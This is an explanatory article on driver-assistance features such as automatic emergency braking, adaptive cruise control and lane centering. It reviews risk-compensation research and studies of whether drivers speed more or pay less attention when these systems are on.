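# Protective and convenience features in AI products: which reduce harm and which invite risk

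## What is the difference between a protective feature and a convenience feature?

A protective feature is an automated function that stays in the background and warns or intervenes only when harm is near. For example, automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision ahead is imminent. A convenience feature continuously does part of a routine task to reduce the user's work. An example is cruise control that also keeps a distance from the car in front.

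The distinction matters for safety because people may act differently once a machine does some of their work. Drivers might go faster, look away more often or make trips they would otherwise have skipped. Researchers use the term "behavioral adaptation" for changes that follow a device's introduction and that its designers did not intend. The same problem can arise with AI products in medicine and software, but the strongest evidence comes from cars, which often have both kinds of feature.

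### One car, one trip

The 2018 and 2019 Nissan Rogue is a good example. Cicchino (2024) described its equipment in detail in *Convenience or safety system*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Every Rogue from those years had automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a forward collision warning that alerts the driver first. Buyers could add adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows to keep a gap to the car ahead. They could also add ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's name for ACC combined with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. This combination is partial automation, meaning that the car handles speed and steering while the driver must supervise.

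Suppose the owner of a Rogue with all these options drives to a town forty miles away, starting on residential streets at 25 mph. AEB works above about 3 mph, so it is active almost immediately, but the owner still steers, brakes and watches for children as in an older car. Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance (a brief steering correction when the car drifts out of its lane) work only at 37 mph and above. On this model, the driver must also switch the steering correction back on for every trip, while the warning keeps its last setting.

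On the freeway the owner turns on ProPILOT Assist and sets it to 70 mph. The system works the pedals and does most of the steering, though Nissan requires hands on the wheel. Partial automation like this removes much of the physical work of driving, but the driver still has to watch the road, and has to watch the automation too. Drivers may have to step in often, especially in heavy traffic, according to the American motoring federation AAA (2025).

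Near the exit, the driver switches off partial automation, glances at a phone and drifts over the lane line. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back. When the traffic ahead stops, the collision warning sounds, the driver does not react, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard. In an hour of driving, partial automation may have run for forty minutes and AEB for two seconds, and on most trips AEB would not brake at all.

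The features on this car, and a few related ones, compare as follows.

| Feature | What it does | When it acts | Routine work it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead | Shortly before a possible impact | None |
| AEB | Brakes when a collision ahead is imminent | In the last moments before impact | None |
| Pedestrian AEB | Does the same for people on foot or on bicycles | In the last moments before impact | None |
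| Lane departure warning | Alerts the driver to a drift out of the lane | At the lane line | None |
| Lane keeping assistance (IIHS's term is lane departure prevention) | Corrects the steering briefly | At the lane line | None |
| Blind spot detection | Warns of a vehicle that the mirrors may not show | While another vehicle is there | None, since the driver must still look |
| ACC | Holds a set speed and keeps a gap | Continuously, once the driver turns it on | Pedal work |
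| Lane centering | Steers to keep the car in mid-lane | Continuously, once the driver turns it on | Most steering |
| Partial automation | Runs ACC and lane centering together under supervision | Continuously, once the driver turns it on | Pedal work and most steering |
| Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) | Warns the driver or restrains the car above the speed limit | Whenever the car exceeds the limit | Little or none |
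| Driver monitoring | Checks whether the driver is watching the road or holding the wheel | Usually while partial automation runs | None |

### What the SAE levels describe

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving into numbered levels. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either speed, as ACC does, or steering. A Level 2 feature, also called partial automation, controls both. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need that person as long as it operates within its limits. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the example.

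A driving automation level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car. The Rogue went from Level 0 to Level 2 and back during its forty-mile trip.

SAE International's levels of driving automation are based on who drives. Its taxonomy leaves out AEB and lane keeping assistance because they supply only "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations" and so do not change the driver's role. The simplified chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) instead places AEB at Level 0, along with blind spot and lane departure warnings. Under both the standard and the chart, a human is driving when only these features are active.

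The levels do not rank features by safety. In the studies that Cicchino cites, AEB with forward collision warning cuts rear-end crash risk by up to half, yet it is at the lowest level. Partial automation is two levels higher, but in IIHS (2024) the president of IIHS compared it to power windows and heated seats, citing a lack of evidence that it prevents crashes. The levels also don't describe what the person behind the wheel is actually doing. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while ACC is running still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it."

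### Two contrasts, and some awkward cases

Protective and convenience features differ in how long they act and in what situations. A protective feature acts for a moment in an emergency, while a convenience feature helps with routine driving for as long as the driver leaves it on. Cicchino makes the same distinction about duration, between "transient" and "sustained" help. The two differences usually coincide because emergencies are shorter than routine driving.

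A feature that runs for long periods is not necessarily a convenience feature. High beam assist, which switches a car's headlights between high and low beam, saves the driver a small chore throughout a night drive, yet Cicchino lists it among crash avoidance features. Driver monitoring runs continuously but saves the driver no work. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) looks protective because it acts only above the speed limit, but a driver who exceeds the limit is not necessarily about to crash, and a version that restrains the car may act for many minutes at a time.

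ACC is the most important case that is hard to classify. Cicchino cites simulator and road studies that associate it with longer gaps, less tailgating and less harsh braking. A longer gap protects the driver. At 70 mph a car covers about 103 feet each second, so an extra half-second of following time gives the driver about 50 more feet to respond. Sustained control might also prevent dangerous situations that a last-moment intervention would come too late to stop. But Cicchino points out that partial automation relies on sensors similar to those of AEB and lane keeping assistance, with the same limitations. ACC will also hold a speed above the legal limit. On the Rogue it works up to 90 mph, faster than the limit on almost any American road. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, the senior vice president for vehicle research at IIHS, put ACC and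 lane centering in a "gray area".

ACC is still a convenience feature by the definitions given at the start, because it does routine work continuously. Those definitions classify features by how they work, whether or not they prevent crashes. Cicchino uses the term somewhat differently, arguing that partial automation "needs to be thought of as a convenience feature" until strong evidence shows a safety benefit. In that usage, a good enough crash study could turn a convenience feature into a safety feature. But if the definition depended on such evidence, the claim that convenience features don't prevent crashes would be true by definition.

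Hardware and sales practice make the two kinds of feature even harder to separate. On the Rogue, AEB and ACC both rely on radar, and every Rogue with ACC also had AEB. In BMW's 2013–2017 models, cars without ACC had radar-only AEB, which on some models worked only up to 35 mph, while cars with ACC also had a camera and AEB that worked across the full speed range. BMW buyers who paid for ACC as a convenience therefore also got better emergency braking. At Levels 3 to 5 the distinction mostly disappears, because SAE International treats crash avoidance at those levels as part of the system that does the driving.

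### Harm as a product of three terms

A simple identity helps to keep track of what a feature might change:

expected harm = exposure × crash rate × severity

Exposure is the amount of the risky activity, such as miles driven in a year. Crash rate is the number of crashes per mile, and severity is the average harm per crash. A hypothetical driver who covers 10,000 miles a year, with 2 crashes per million miles and an average loss of $30,000 per crash, has an expected loss of 0.02 × $30,000, or $600 a year. If a feature cuts the crash rate by 10 percent but makes driving so much less tiring that the same person drives 15 percent more miles, the expected loss rises to 0.90 × 1.15 × $600, or $621 a year, even though each mile is safer. The break-even point is an increase in travel of about 11 percent, because 1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11.

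The number of crashes depends on the conditions of travel as well as the distance. According to Cicchino's paper, interstates accounted for 26 percent of miles driven in the United States in 2021 but only 10 percent of crashes, so their crash rate per mile was a little under a third of the rate on other roads. A proper calculation therefore computes the product separately for each kind of road, time of day and state of the driver, then adds the results. A feature that drew people from local streets onto freeways could reduce crashes without changing how far they drive.

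Protective features can affect mainly the last two terms. AEB can lower the crash rate by preventing collisions, and it can lower severity by slowing the car before a collision it can't prevent. It gives drivers little obvious reason to drive more, because an ordinary trip feels the same with or without it. But drivers who know they have it could come to rely on it, and a feature can't protect anyone while it is switched off. Cicchino cites earlier research finding that only about half of drivers keep lane keeping assistance on, even in cars that remember the setting.

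Convenience features could raise or lower crash rate, severity and exposure. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) might lower the crash rate by keeping longer gaps, or raise it if the driver stops watching. A higher set speed would make crashes more severe. Less effort per mile might raise exposure, or lead a tired person to start a drive they would otherwise have put off until morning. These effects also depend on how much people use the feature, which varies widely. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,466 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that among owners whose cars had ACC, about 17 percent used it almost every time they drove and 8 percent never did.

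### What buyers believe they are getting

Mason and colleagues observe that continuous driving support is "typically considered" a convenience, but safety benefits influenced the decision of 29 percent of people who had bought a new car with ACC, slightly more than the 28 percent who mentioned a test drive. The share was 21 percent for lane centering. These buyers were not all confused, since ACC may well lengthen the gaps between cars, and some buyers may have had the whole package in mind, including AEB. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online survey platform, and few were older or lacked a college education.

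The same survey tested drivers' knowledge with 28 true-or-false statements. Two of the false ones were that ACC provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent, and that lane centering steers only when the car is close to a lane line or crossing it. Both confuse a convenience feature with its protective counterpart, since the first describes AEB and the second describes lane keeping assistance. Buyers answered about two-thirds of the 28 correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. Fewer than one buyer in six recalled hearing from sellers about the systems' operating requirements or about when the systems might not work as expected.

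Published descriptions are not consistent either. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, listed ACC and lane centering among systems that "add convenience" when it reported a survey of more than 47,000 members. Its *CR Delivers Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Guidelines to Automakers* lists the same two features with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance as "high-tech safety systems." Cicchino notes that some carmakers have promoted partial automation as a safety improvement. *Consumer Comfort With Autonomous Tech Trails Automaker Advances*, on the car-sales site Cars.com, reported that many drivers in an IIHS survey thought hands-free lane centering would make driving safer as well as more comfortable.

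A wrong label is dangerous if it leads someone to think supervision is optional. *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (Reuters, 2026) reports that transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance among the biggest risks to road safety, along with distraction from in-car features. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that American drivers' preferences had shifted toward Level 2 automation, so more people may soon have the chance to make this mistake.

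People who regularly use partial automation also misunderstand it. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53 percent were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The three groups differed in age and sex, which may explain part of the gap. IIHS suspected that design and marketing also contributed. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, while Nissan included the word "Assist" in its system's name.

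## Why might help from a machine lead people to take more risk?

A driver who believes that a car can drive itself has a reason to watch the road less. Even a driver who understands the equipment perfectly may take more risk, because safer equipment makes risky driving less dangerous. With better brakes, a driver can follow the car ahead a little more closely at no greater danger than before, and perhaps get home sooner. In a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, Hedlund described this as the idea that people "use up" the additional safety. Researchers call it risk compensation, and they disagree about why people do it and how much of the safety people use up.

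### Four explanations

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as a faster trip. He studied American rules from the mid to late 1960s that required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Most of these made a crash less likely to kill the people in the car. In Peltzman's view, that made reckless driving less dangerous for drivers, so they did more of it. He compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he added that the rules had caused more accidents. *A critical analysis of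 Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), which disputes his result, summarizes it as a finding that deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

Peltzman's complete offset came from his statistics, and his reasoning does not require it. A driver given extra safety might keep part of it and use the rest to drive faster, much as people save part of a pay rise and spend the rest.

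The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He proposed that people have a target level of risk, which they accept for the benefits of a risky activity. If they perceive less risk than that, they become less careful until the perceived risk returns to the target. In *Safety Incentive Programmes* (2011) and a companion encyclopedia article, Wilde compared this to a thermostat, where a weak heater may make the temperature swing but only a new setting changes the average. His theory predicts that safety equipment can lower the number of accidents per mile, but not per hour on the road or per head of population unless it changes the target. If a new freeway halves the crash rate per mile and people drive twice as many miles in an hour, the hourly rate stays the same.

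Much of Wilde's evidence comes from roads. In New South Wales, speeds were 3.2 km/h higher for every additional 30 cm of lane width. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road sections and compared them with 586 km of road without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometer did not fall. These results show compensation, but they don't show that drivers were aiming for a fixed level of risk, because wide lanes and visible edges also make a car easier to steer.

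The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed that drivers regulate the difficulty of the task, so they speed up or follow more closely when driving becomes easier. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) discusses his theory alongside Wilde's, since both propose that drivers keep something constant. In Fuller's theory, however, drivers need not think about crashing at all. His theory suggests that convenience features should change behavior more than automatic emergency braking (AEB) does, because AEB doesn't make ordinary driving easier.

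Another claim is that people adapt only to devices they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes invite faster driving while shatterproof windshields do not. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans reviewed several decades of such cases in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of his book on traffic safety. He knew of no measurable response to a safety change that was invisible to road users. He also found little response to some highly visible devices, such as seat belts, that reduce injury in a crash but do not make a crash less likely. Drivers notice the effect of better brakes on every trip, but a belt helps only in a crash, which most of them hardly expect.

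Whether people notice a device can depend on the situation. Evans thought he had been at greatest risk of a rear-end collision when he was a passenger in a car with an experimental radar-braking device, during a demonstration of how it prevented them.

One experiment suggests that people can take more risk without knowing they have protection. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted adults with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They described the headgear only as an eye tracker, and the laboratory tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. People in helmets still scored higher on risk-taking than those in caps. The researchers suggested that the helmet had unconsciously reminded people of safety. A car's automatic emergency braking gives no such physical reminder on most trips,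 so the result may apply less to background features than to helmets.

Applied to two features from the Nissan Rogue, the explanations give different predictions.

| Explanation | What drivers respond to | Likely response to AEB | Likely response to lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic offset | The expected cost of risky driving | Some extra risk, if they believe AEB makes crashes rarer or milder | Some extra risk, if they believe it makes crashes rarer |
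| Target level of risk | A gap between perceived and accepted risk | Enough extra risk to restore the target | The same, if it makes them feel safer |
| Task difficulty | How hard the driving is | Little, since ordinary driving is no easier | More speed or more side activities, since steering is easier |
| Noticeability | Changes they can perceive | Little, while AEB stays in the background | More, since it acts all the time |

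Noticeability concerns when people adapt rather than why, so it is compatible with any of the other three.

### How much extra risk cancels a benefit?

Suppose a device cuts the risk of a crash by a share e, and drivers then behave in a way that raises it by a share b. If the original risk was R, the new risk is

R × (1 − e) × (1 + b).

The benefit vanishes when this equals R. Dividing both sides by R gives (1 − e)(1 + b) = 1, and solving for b gives

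b = e/(1 − e).

The same rule gave the 11 percent break-even point in the earlier mileage example. To cancel a 49 percent cut, behavior would have to raise risk by 96 percent. The required increase grows faster than the benefit because the behavior acts on the smaller risk that remains. Wilde illustrated his theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as usual and leads smokers to smoke twice as much, which is the break-even point for e = 0.5.

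When people respond to a safety device by taking more risk, they can still keep most of a large benefit. If a device cuts drivers' risk by 49 percent and their riskier driving then raises it by 20 percent, the remaining risk is 0.51 × 1.20, or about 61 percent of the original, a net reduction of about 39 percent.

The formula is misleading if e and b refer to different crashes. AEB mainly prevents rear-end collisions, but a driver who goes faster because of it is also more likely to run off the road. If s is the share of all crashes that the device addresses, the device cuts total crashes by only se, and the break-even increase is se/(1 − se). For example, if rear-end collisions made up 30 percent of crashes, a device that prevented 49 percent of them would cut the total by 14.7 percent. A 17 percent increase in risk across all crashes would cancel that reduction.

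For a convenience feature that prevents no crashes, e is zero and so is the break-even increase, so any extra risk-taking makes the driver worse off. This is a reason to worry more about behavior with lane centering than with AEB, even if drivers responded equally to both.

Evans expressed the same idea with a feedback parameter, f:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody adapts.

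People do not adapt when f is 0. Between 0 and −1, their adaptation cancels part of the benefit, at −1 it cancels all of it, and below −1 the device makes things worse. The value of f equals −b(1 − e)/e, which is about −0.21 in the example with a 49 percent cut and 20 percent riskier driving.

### Why offsets are usually partial

Risk homeostasis implies that f should be −1 for any device that leaves people's target level of risk unchanged. Evans found values throughout the range. He estimated f at between −0.1 and 0.2 for mandatory seat belts, partly because researchers who watched drivers on real roads found that those legally required to wear belts behaved much like those who did not wear them. Drivers in Sweden took a curve faster on studded tires than on ordinary ones, but still kept a larger margin against skidding.

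In an experiment on private roads, drivers in a stationary car had to decide whether to cross in front of an approaching one. When the experimenters gave the stationary car more acceleration, it needed 0.50 seconds less to cross safely, and the drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They gave up about three-quarters of the added safety margin.

People can also overcompensate. A five-year study of 400 painted crosswalks and 400 unpainted ones found that, per person crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in the painted ones. Evans suggested that the paint made pedestrians feel safe but didn't make approaching drivers more careful.

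A more basic objection to a fixed target is that actual risk varies so widely between roads. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstates, and Evans argued that converting the figures to crashes per hour could not remove such a gap. To hold their risk constant, drivers would have to be far more careful on the rural roads. Wilde's theory allows a lasting difference between target and actual risk when people consistently misjudge the danger, but that allowance makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Evans complained that its claims had changed with each refutation until no observation could test them.

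Evans also doubted the assumption in economic models that drivers weigh time saved against danger. He cited an August survey in Kuwait in which 30 percent of car occupants were driving around in the air conditioning with no particular destination. The objection is weaker than it looks, because people can trade safety for pleasure or relaxation as well as for time.

Other researchers challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reported that his equations for trends over time were unstable when reconstructed and left out important factors. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985) used a richer data set in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset and an important reduction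 in deaths. Outside traffic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to each other when masks were worn during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that this offset at most part of the masks' protection.

### The Munich taxis

The classic case for strong compensation is a study of anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking so the driver can still steer. On test tracks, cars with these brakes stopped in shorter distances and avoided obstacles better. A German analyst had predicted that fitting them to every car in the country would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

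Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested anti-lock brakes with Munich taxi drivers. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without the brakes, recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, and collected data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, according to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. German insurers also found higher crash rates in cars with anti-lock brakes, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them, a problem the taxi study avoided by assigning the cabs at random.

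Among the taxis, some types of crash became less common and others more common, but the total did not change. The drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to drive less carefully on snow and ice than the better brakes justified. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

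Wilde counts this study as evidence for risk homeostasis, and the number of crashes fits his theory well. But the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concluded that anti-lock brakes probably reduced harm, though by less than expected. Anti-lock brakes were also likely to show a large offset, because drivers can feel the difference they make and the expected benefit was small. By the break-even formula, a 10 to 15 percent cut in crashes disappears if behavior raises risk by only 11 to 18 percent. The result is therefore a poor guide to a device that halves the crashes it addresses.

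### Steering help in a simulator

Anti-lock brakes help only when the driver brakes hard, but steering assistance can act all the time. Melman and colleagues tested whether this assistance made people drive faster. Their 24 volunteers, aged 23 to 52, each drove under four conditions in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car was 1.8 meters wide and the lane 2.2 meters, which left 20 cm between the car and the cones on each side. A red dot appeared on the screen whenever the car hit a cone. The 13.9 km route ended in a sharp curve that the car could not hold above about 125 km/h.

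The researchers asked people to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible, and declined to answer questions about speed. Before each run, the drivers practiced for about six minutes. For the assisted conditions, the researchers explained how the guidance worked and had the drivers try it. The order of the conditions varied between drivers.

In the assisted conditions, a motor applied a turning force, or torque, to the steering wheel while the driver kept both hands on it. The system predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead. From this it calculated a lateral error, meaning the distance from the center of the lane, and a heading error, meaning how far the car pointed away from the correct direction. The conditions differed in what happened next:

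- Unaided: no guidance torque, only the wheel's natural tendency to straighten.
- Continuous: torque = 2.0 × (0.08 × lateral error + 0.9 × heading error), at every speed.
- Edge-only: no torque until the predicted lateral error reached 0.2 meters, the point at which the car would touch a cone. After that, torque = 2.0 × 0.08 × lateral error, until the error fell below 0.1 meters.
- Fading: the same as continuous guidance up to 125 km/h. From there to 130 km/h the system multiplied the torque by (130 − speed)/5, which brought it down to zero, and it gave no help at higher speeds.

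Continuous guidance resembles lane centering, although the driver still steers. Edge-only guidance works on the same principle as lane keeping assistance.

| | Unaided | Continuous | Edge-only | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 108.3 | 106.4 |
| Share of time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 13.4% | 5.3% |
| Share of time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
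| Mean distance from lane center (cm) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated workload (% of scale) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 33.3 |
| Median time to reach the lane edge (s) | 1.32 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 2.09 |

With continuous guidance, people drove 7.6 km/h (about 7 percent) faster than without help. They also drove significantly faster than with fading guidance. Their speeds with edge-only guidance did not differ significantly from their speeds without help. But the 5 km/h difference between continuous and edge-only guidance was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that edge-only guidance leads to less speeding than continuous guidance.

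All three kinds of guidance kept the car in its lane better, cutting the time it spent outside the cones roughly in half. Edge-only guidance barely changed the average distance from the center, which is unsurprising because it was inactive 84 percent of the time.

The fading guidance condition best distinguishes between the explanations. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never exceeded 125 km/h with it, and over the whole experiment it was identical to continuous guidance for about 95 percent of the driving time. The drivers rated the two as equally easy. If people speed up until driving is as hard as before, those who stayed below 125 km/h should have driven equally fast with both. Noticeability doesn't explain the difference either, since both systems were working and perceptible nearly all the time. The researchers suggested that people limited their speed with fading guidance because they had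 learned in practice that the help would disappear at high speed. Drivers apparently responded to what they expected the system to do as well as to what it was doing, which is why fading has also attracted interest as a product design.

The extra speed did not cancel the benefit on this road. Even at 113 km/h, drivers with continuous guidance had more time before they would reach the lane edge than unaided drivers had at 106. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), two of whom had worked on the 2017 study, later wrote in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* that speeding had negated the safety and comfort benefits found at a fixed speed. The 2017 measurements of lane keeping and workload do not support that claim.

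The extra speed leaves drivers less time to react when the guidance fails or can't handle a situation. In the final sharp curve, lane keeping did not differ significantly between conditions, but two drivers using continuous guidance made the largest errors, 1.4 and 0.6 meters, after entering the curve at 135 and 117 km/h.

Drivers can't be hurt in a simulator, and this one had no other traffic. The narrow lane and red dots may also have made the benefit of guidance unusually obvious. An earlier simulator study without the narrow lane or dots found no significant difference in speed between 12 assisted and 12 unaided drivers, though a study that small could easily miss one. The Delft drivers spent only about 13 minutes with each condition, and Melman and colleagues thought the effect might grow as people came to trust the system. It would take separate evidence to show whether people speed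 with similar features on real roads.

### When automation makes people more cautious

Automation can also make people take fewer risks. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) suspected that this happens when a machine weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their own actions and their effects. In three experiments, students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a small amount of money, but a balloon that burst earned nothing, and students did not know in advance when a balloon would burst. The main measure of risk-taking was the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

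In the first experiment, 55 people pumped some balloons by hand. With other balloons, they started the inflation and a computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they pressed a key to stop. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation. A weaker sense of agency might explain the difference, but people may also have stopped earlier with automation because the balloon kept getting closer to bursting while they hesitated, which doesn't happen when pumping by hand.

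The second experiment avoided this problem by having the computer do the inflating in every condition. The researchers varied how much control the 43 participants had over the start: whether they pressed a key, which key and when. People rated their control at 3.8 on a seven-point scale with the most automation, compared with 5.1 when they controlled the whole start. Pumps rose from 20.5 at high automation to 21.2 at medium and 21.7 at low, with no further significant change when people had full control. Statistically, the ratings of control accounted for the entire effect. That fits the hypothesis, but the effect was only about one pump, and the researchers measured the feeling of control rather than changing it independently.

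The third experiment added a warning that flashed when a balloon had reached 45 to 55 percent of its capacity. The warning appeared on 20, 50 or 80 percent of balloons, and the 51 participants knew which rate applied. They pumped an average of 32.5 times at the 20 percent rate, 34.6 at 50 percent and 37.4 at 80 percent. They also felt more in control as the warning became more reliable, but this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

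Most of the remainder may be sensible, because after a warning at pump 20, a balloon could not burst before about pump 36, so someone who had learned the pattern could safely keep pumping for a while. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly with the reliability of the warnings. People seem to have used more reliable warnings mainly to earn more money rather than to lose fewer balloons, which is the kind of trade Peltzman attributed to drivers.

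## Do drivers speed more and watch the road less when assistance is on?

In several studies on real roads, drivers broke the speed limit more often, or for longer at a time, when adaptive cruise control (ACC) was on. Some drivers also paid less attention when the car also steered. But drivers choose when to switch these systems on, so the road and the traffic could explain part of the difference. Most of the studies are small, and some of the most striking figures on attention come from a few minutes of observed behavior.

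### Speeding on highways around Boston

In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) observed 40 Boston-area drivers, lending each a car for about four weeks. Half drove a 2016 Range Rover Evoque with ACC, and half drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. A camera facing the instrument panel recorded when each system was on.

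The researchers counted only stretches of limited-access highway where traffic flowed freely, meaning the car traveled no more than 5 mph below the limit for at least 30 seconds. On these stretches, drivers were over the limit 77 percent of the time when driving by hand, 95 percent with ACC and 96 percent with Pilot Assist. In an earlier version of the paper, by Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2021), drivers who were speeding exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph by hand, 7.0 mph with ACC and 7.1 mph with Pilot Assist.

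Lane centering added almost nothing to the effect of adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the Delft simulator, by contrast, steering guidance alone led people to drive faster, but those drivers controlled their own speed with the pedals, without ACC.

The differences were largest in 55 mph zones. According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), speeders there averaged about 8 mph over the limit, compared with 5 mph in 60 and 65 mph zones, and assistance added a little more than 1 mph. IIHS suggested that the controls might be partly responsible, because both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph, so a driver who finds 60 mph slightly slow can switch to 65 by pressing a button.

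### What the extra speed means for fatal crashes

IIHS estimated that this extra speed raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent, using "a common formula" that it did not name. The standard formula of this kind is the power model:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (speed after ÷ speed before)^x

The exponent x depends on how serious the crashes are. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives theoretical values of 2 for crashes with slight injuries, 3 for serious injuries and 4 for fatal crashes. With an exponent of 4, a 10 percent rise in speed means about 46 percent more fatal crashes, because 1.1^4 ≈ 1.46. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) compared the model with 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well.

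The Boston figures allow a rough check of the IIHS estimate. Take a road with a 65 mph limit, and assume that drivers who are not speeding travel at exactly the limit:

- Average speed by hand: 65 + 0.77 × 6.1 = 69.7 mph
- Average speed with ACC: 65 + 0.95 × 7.0 = 71.65 mph
- Ratio of the two: 71.65 ÷ 69.7 ≈ 1.028
- Change in fatal crashes: 1.028^4 ≈ 1.12, or 12 percent more

The estimated increase in risk is close to 10 percent. It would be somewhat higher if drivers traveled slightly below the limit, instead of at it, when they weren't speeding. More than half of the increase comes from drivers spending more time over the limit. For a driver who was already speeding, going 7.0 mph over the limit instead of 6.1 raises the risk by only about 5 percent.

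The choice of exponent matters more than these details. For fatal crashes on rural roads, SWOV reports a best estimate of 4.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 5.3, which gives an increase of 8 to 16 percent. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used newer studies and found exponents between 5.5 and 6.7 for deaths, which would imply 16 to 20 percent more deaths. It also found that the relationship is the same for an individual driver as for the average speed of traffic. The calculation depends on this because it concerns particular drivers rather than everyone on the road.

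But the model is unreliable at high speeds. Elvik and colleagues obtained an exponent of about 10 for traffic starting at 100 to 110 km/h and about 16 for 110 to 120 km/h. These exponents imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which the researchers considered implausible. The speeds in the Boston example, 65 to 72 mph (105 to 116 km/h), fall within the 100 to 120 km/h range.

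The IIHS estimate also accounts only for speed. The study had no crash data and did not measure following distance, so it could not account for drivers who chose both a higher speed and a longer gap. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from ACC braking earlier and more gently than people do. To cancel a 12 percent increase, such benefits would have to cut fatal crashes by about 11 percent (1 − 1/1.12). Longer gaps help mainly in crashes with the vehicle ahead, while extra speed makes nearly every kind of crash worse.

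### Longer episodes, sometimes with lower peaks

Another MIT study, *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior* (Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman, 2025), found a similar pattern in different cars. Researchers recorded 24 drivers for a month each, over about 38,000 miles. Twelve drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and twelve a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. Speeding meant at least three consecutive seconds above the limit. On interstates and divided highways, episodes of speeding lasted 2.9 times as long with partial automation as with manual driving, and drivers exceeded the limit by 1.3 times as much. The typical excess on these roads was 3.5 to 4 mph, so the difference was about 1 mph, much as in Boston.

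The share of time over the limit, which Monfort and colleagues measured, is a better guide to how much people speed than the length of each episode, because longer episodes do not necessarily mean more speeding in total. Someone driving by hand near the limit may drift above and below it many times in ten minutes, producing many short episodes, while a car that holds 5 mph over the limit for the same time produces a single long one.

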